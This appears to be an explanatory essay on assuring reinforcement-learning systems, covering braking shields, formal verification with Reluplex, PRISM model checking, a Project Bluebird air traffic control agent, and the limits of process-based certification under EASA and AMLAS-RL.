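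At 1 metre per second, with braking at 2 m/s² and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the stopping distance is 0.35 metres. A shield that brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than that will prevent the collision however badly the policy has learned. Because the shield is a simple rule, engineers can write and test it by the usual methods.

The rule still depends on assumptions. On a wet floor where the vehicle brakes at only 1 m/s², it needs 0.6 metres to stop, so the shield acts too late. The rule also depends on the obstacle sensor working. The method needs a safe action to fall back on, which is easier to find for a delivery vehicle than for an aircraft, because the aircraft can't stop in mid-air.

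Preventing collisions may also cause other failures. If the policy keeps driving the vehicle towards the obstacle and the shield keeps stopping it, the vehicle will run out of energy before it reaches the goal. The team therefore has to test the policy and shield together.

In ordinary aviation engineering, an independent backup can sometimes justify a lower assurance level for the part it protects. Issue 02 doesn't allow this for items inside the learned component until there is more experience. Under that rule, a shield can make an RL system safer without making the learned part easier to approve.

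*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes linking every safety claim to the assumptions it depends on and checking those assumptions during operation. In the braking example, the vehicle could measure its deceleration at each stop. If the deceleration fell below 2 m/s², the operator would know that the shield's safety argument no longer held and could limit the vehicle's speed.

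### Mathematical proofs

Formal verification can cover every input in a range, which testing can't. Suppose a tiny network sets a vehicle's speed from its distance $d$ to an obstacle:

$$\text{speed} = \max(0,\ 2d - 0.4)$$

We want to prove that the speed never exceeds 0.2 metres per second when the distance $d$ to the obstacle is at most 0.3 metres. If $d$ is at most 0.2, the speed is zero. If $d$ is between 0.2 and 0.3, the speed is $2d - 0.4$, which is at most 0.2. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many distances up to 0.3 metres.

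Larger networks of this type contain many such max functions, and each can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce $2^{300}$ cases. A practical solver therefore has to rule out most cases without examining them individually. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes an early solver of this kind, Reluplex, which researchers used to check ten properties of neural networks for ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

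A proof about single decisions doesn't show what happens over a whole flight, which also depends on how the aircraft moves, what other aircraft do and whether the sensor readings are correct.

The York example used *probabilistic model checking*, which does deal with sequences. The verification team reduced the simulation to a model whose states record the vehicle's energy, its distances from the obstacle and the unsafe zones, and whether it has crashed or arrived. They used 5,000 runs to estimate the probability of moving between these states. The program PRISM then calculated a 60.4% chance of reaching the goal and a 5.8% chance of a collision.

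PRISM's calculation is exact for the simplified model, but the model comes from a finite number of simulated runs. The model also leaves out the vehicle's direction of travel, so a vehicle heading for the obstacle and one driving away from it can be in the same state, although they face very different risks.

Someone also has to translate the requirements into formulas correctly. In the published paper, the codes for "collision" and "goal" are swapped in the formulas. As written, the formulas require the vehicle to crash on at least 60% of missions and arrive on at most 10%. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so this is probably a slip in the text, but a computer would still have checked the wrong formulas without flagging the mistake.

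### An air traffic control agent

Project Bluebird, a British research project on AI for air traffic control, is a more realistic setting for these questions. Assurance Platform's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study in AI assurance, describes an agent that learns in a simulator called BluebirdDT. The agent receives data such as the distances between aircraft, their vertical separation and how far each has strayed from its route. Its reward has several objectives, including keeping aircraft safely apart.

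The trained policy stays fixed during a trial on live traffic data, which makes it much easier to tell which version the evidence applies to. The agent doesn't communicate directly with pilots. If aircraft in the trial follow a human controller's instructions, the trial can't show the consequences of the agent's choices, just as a silent test of the sepsis policy can't. That evidence would still have to come from the simulator.

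The agent would probably count as Level 1 if a controller decides whether to pass on each suggestion. But the controller can reject a bad suggestion only if there is time to notice it and work out an alternative. EASA warned in its September overview that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. A trial should therefore also include deliberately bad suggestions, preferably in a simulator, and measure how often controllers catch them.

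### Does following the process make a system safe?

A company could complete all six stages of AMLAS-RL, or every step of the W, and still produce an unsafe system. The documents show that people did the work, but the work could be poor or the requirements wrong. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software responded to faulty sensor readings by repeatedly pushing the nose down, largely as its designers had specified. Tracing that code to its requirements would not have revealed that the requirements were dangerous.

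AMLAS-RL has this limitation too. It assumes that the safety requirements from the first stage are correct and leaves the evidence for them to the wider safety case. A 60% success rate may be adequate for a demonstration, but the later stages would not reveal if it were far too low.

Direct testing can't replace the process, because it would take billions of hours to show that catastrophic failures are rare enough. The process makes some errors more likely to be found. In the York example, a separate team chose the starts near the obstacle and found a weakness that was hidden by the developers' average.

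I think regulators should require process evidence, but how much they rely on it should depend on its track record. Conventional aviation software has been in service for decades, so regulators know fairly well how development assurance performs in practice. Learning assurance has almost no such record, especially for RL. EASA's decision to start with less critical functions is therefore sensible, because mistakes in the method can be discovered where they do less harm. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the proposed rules likewise encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". Even so, a good record at level D would be weak evidence for level A, because a few thousand hours without a minor failure cannot show that a system would run for a billion hours without a catastrophic one.
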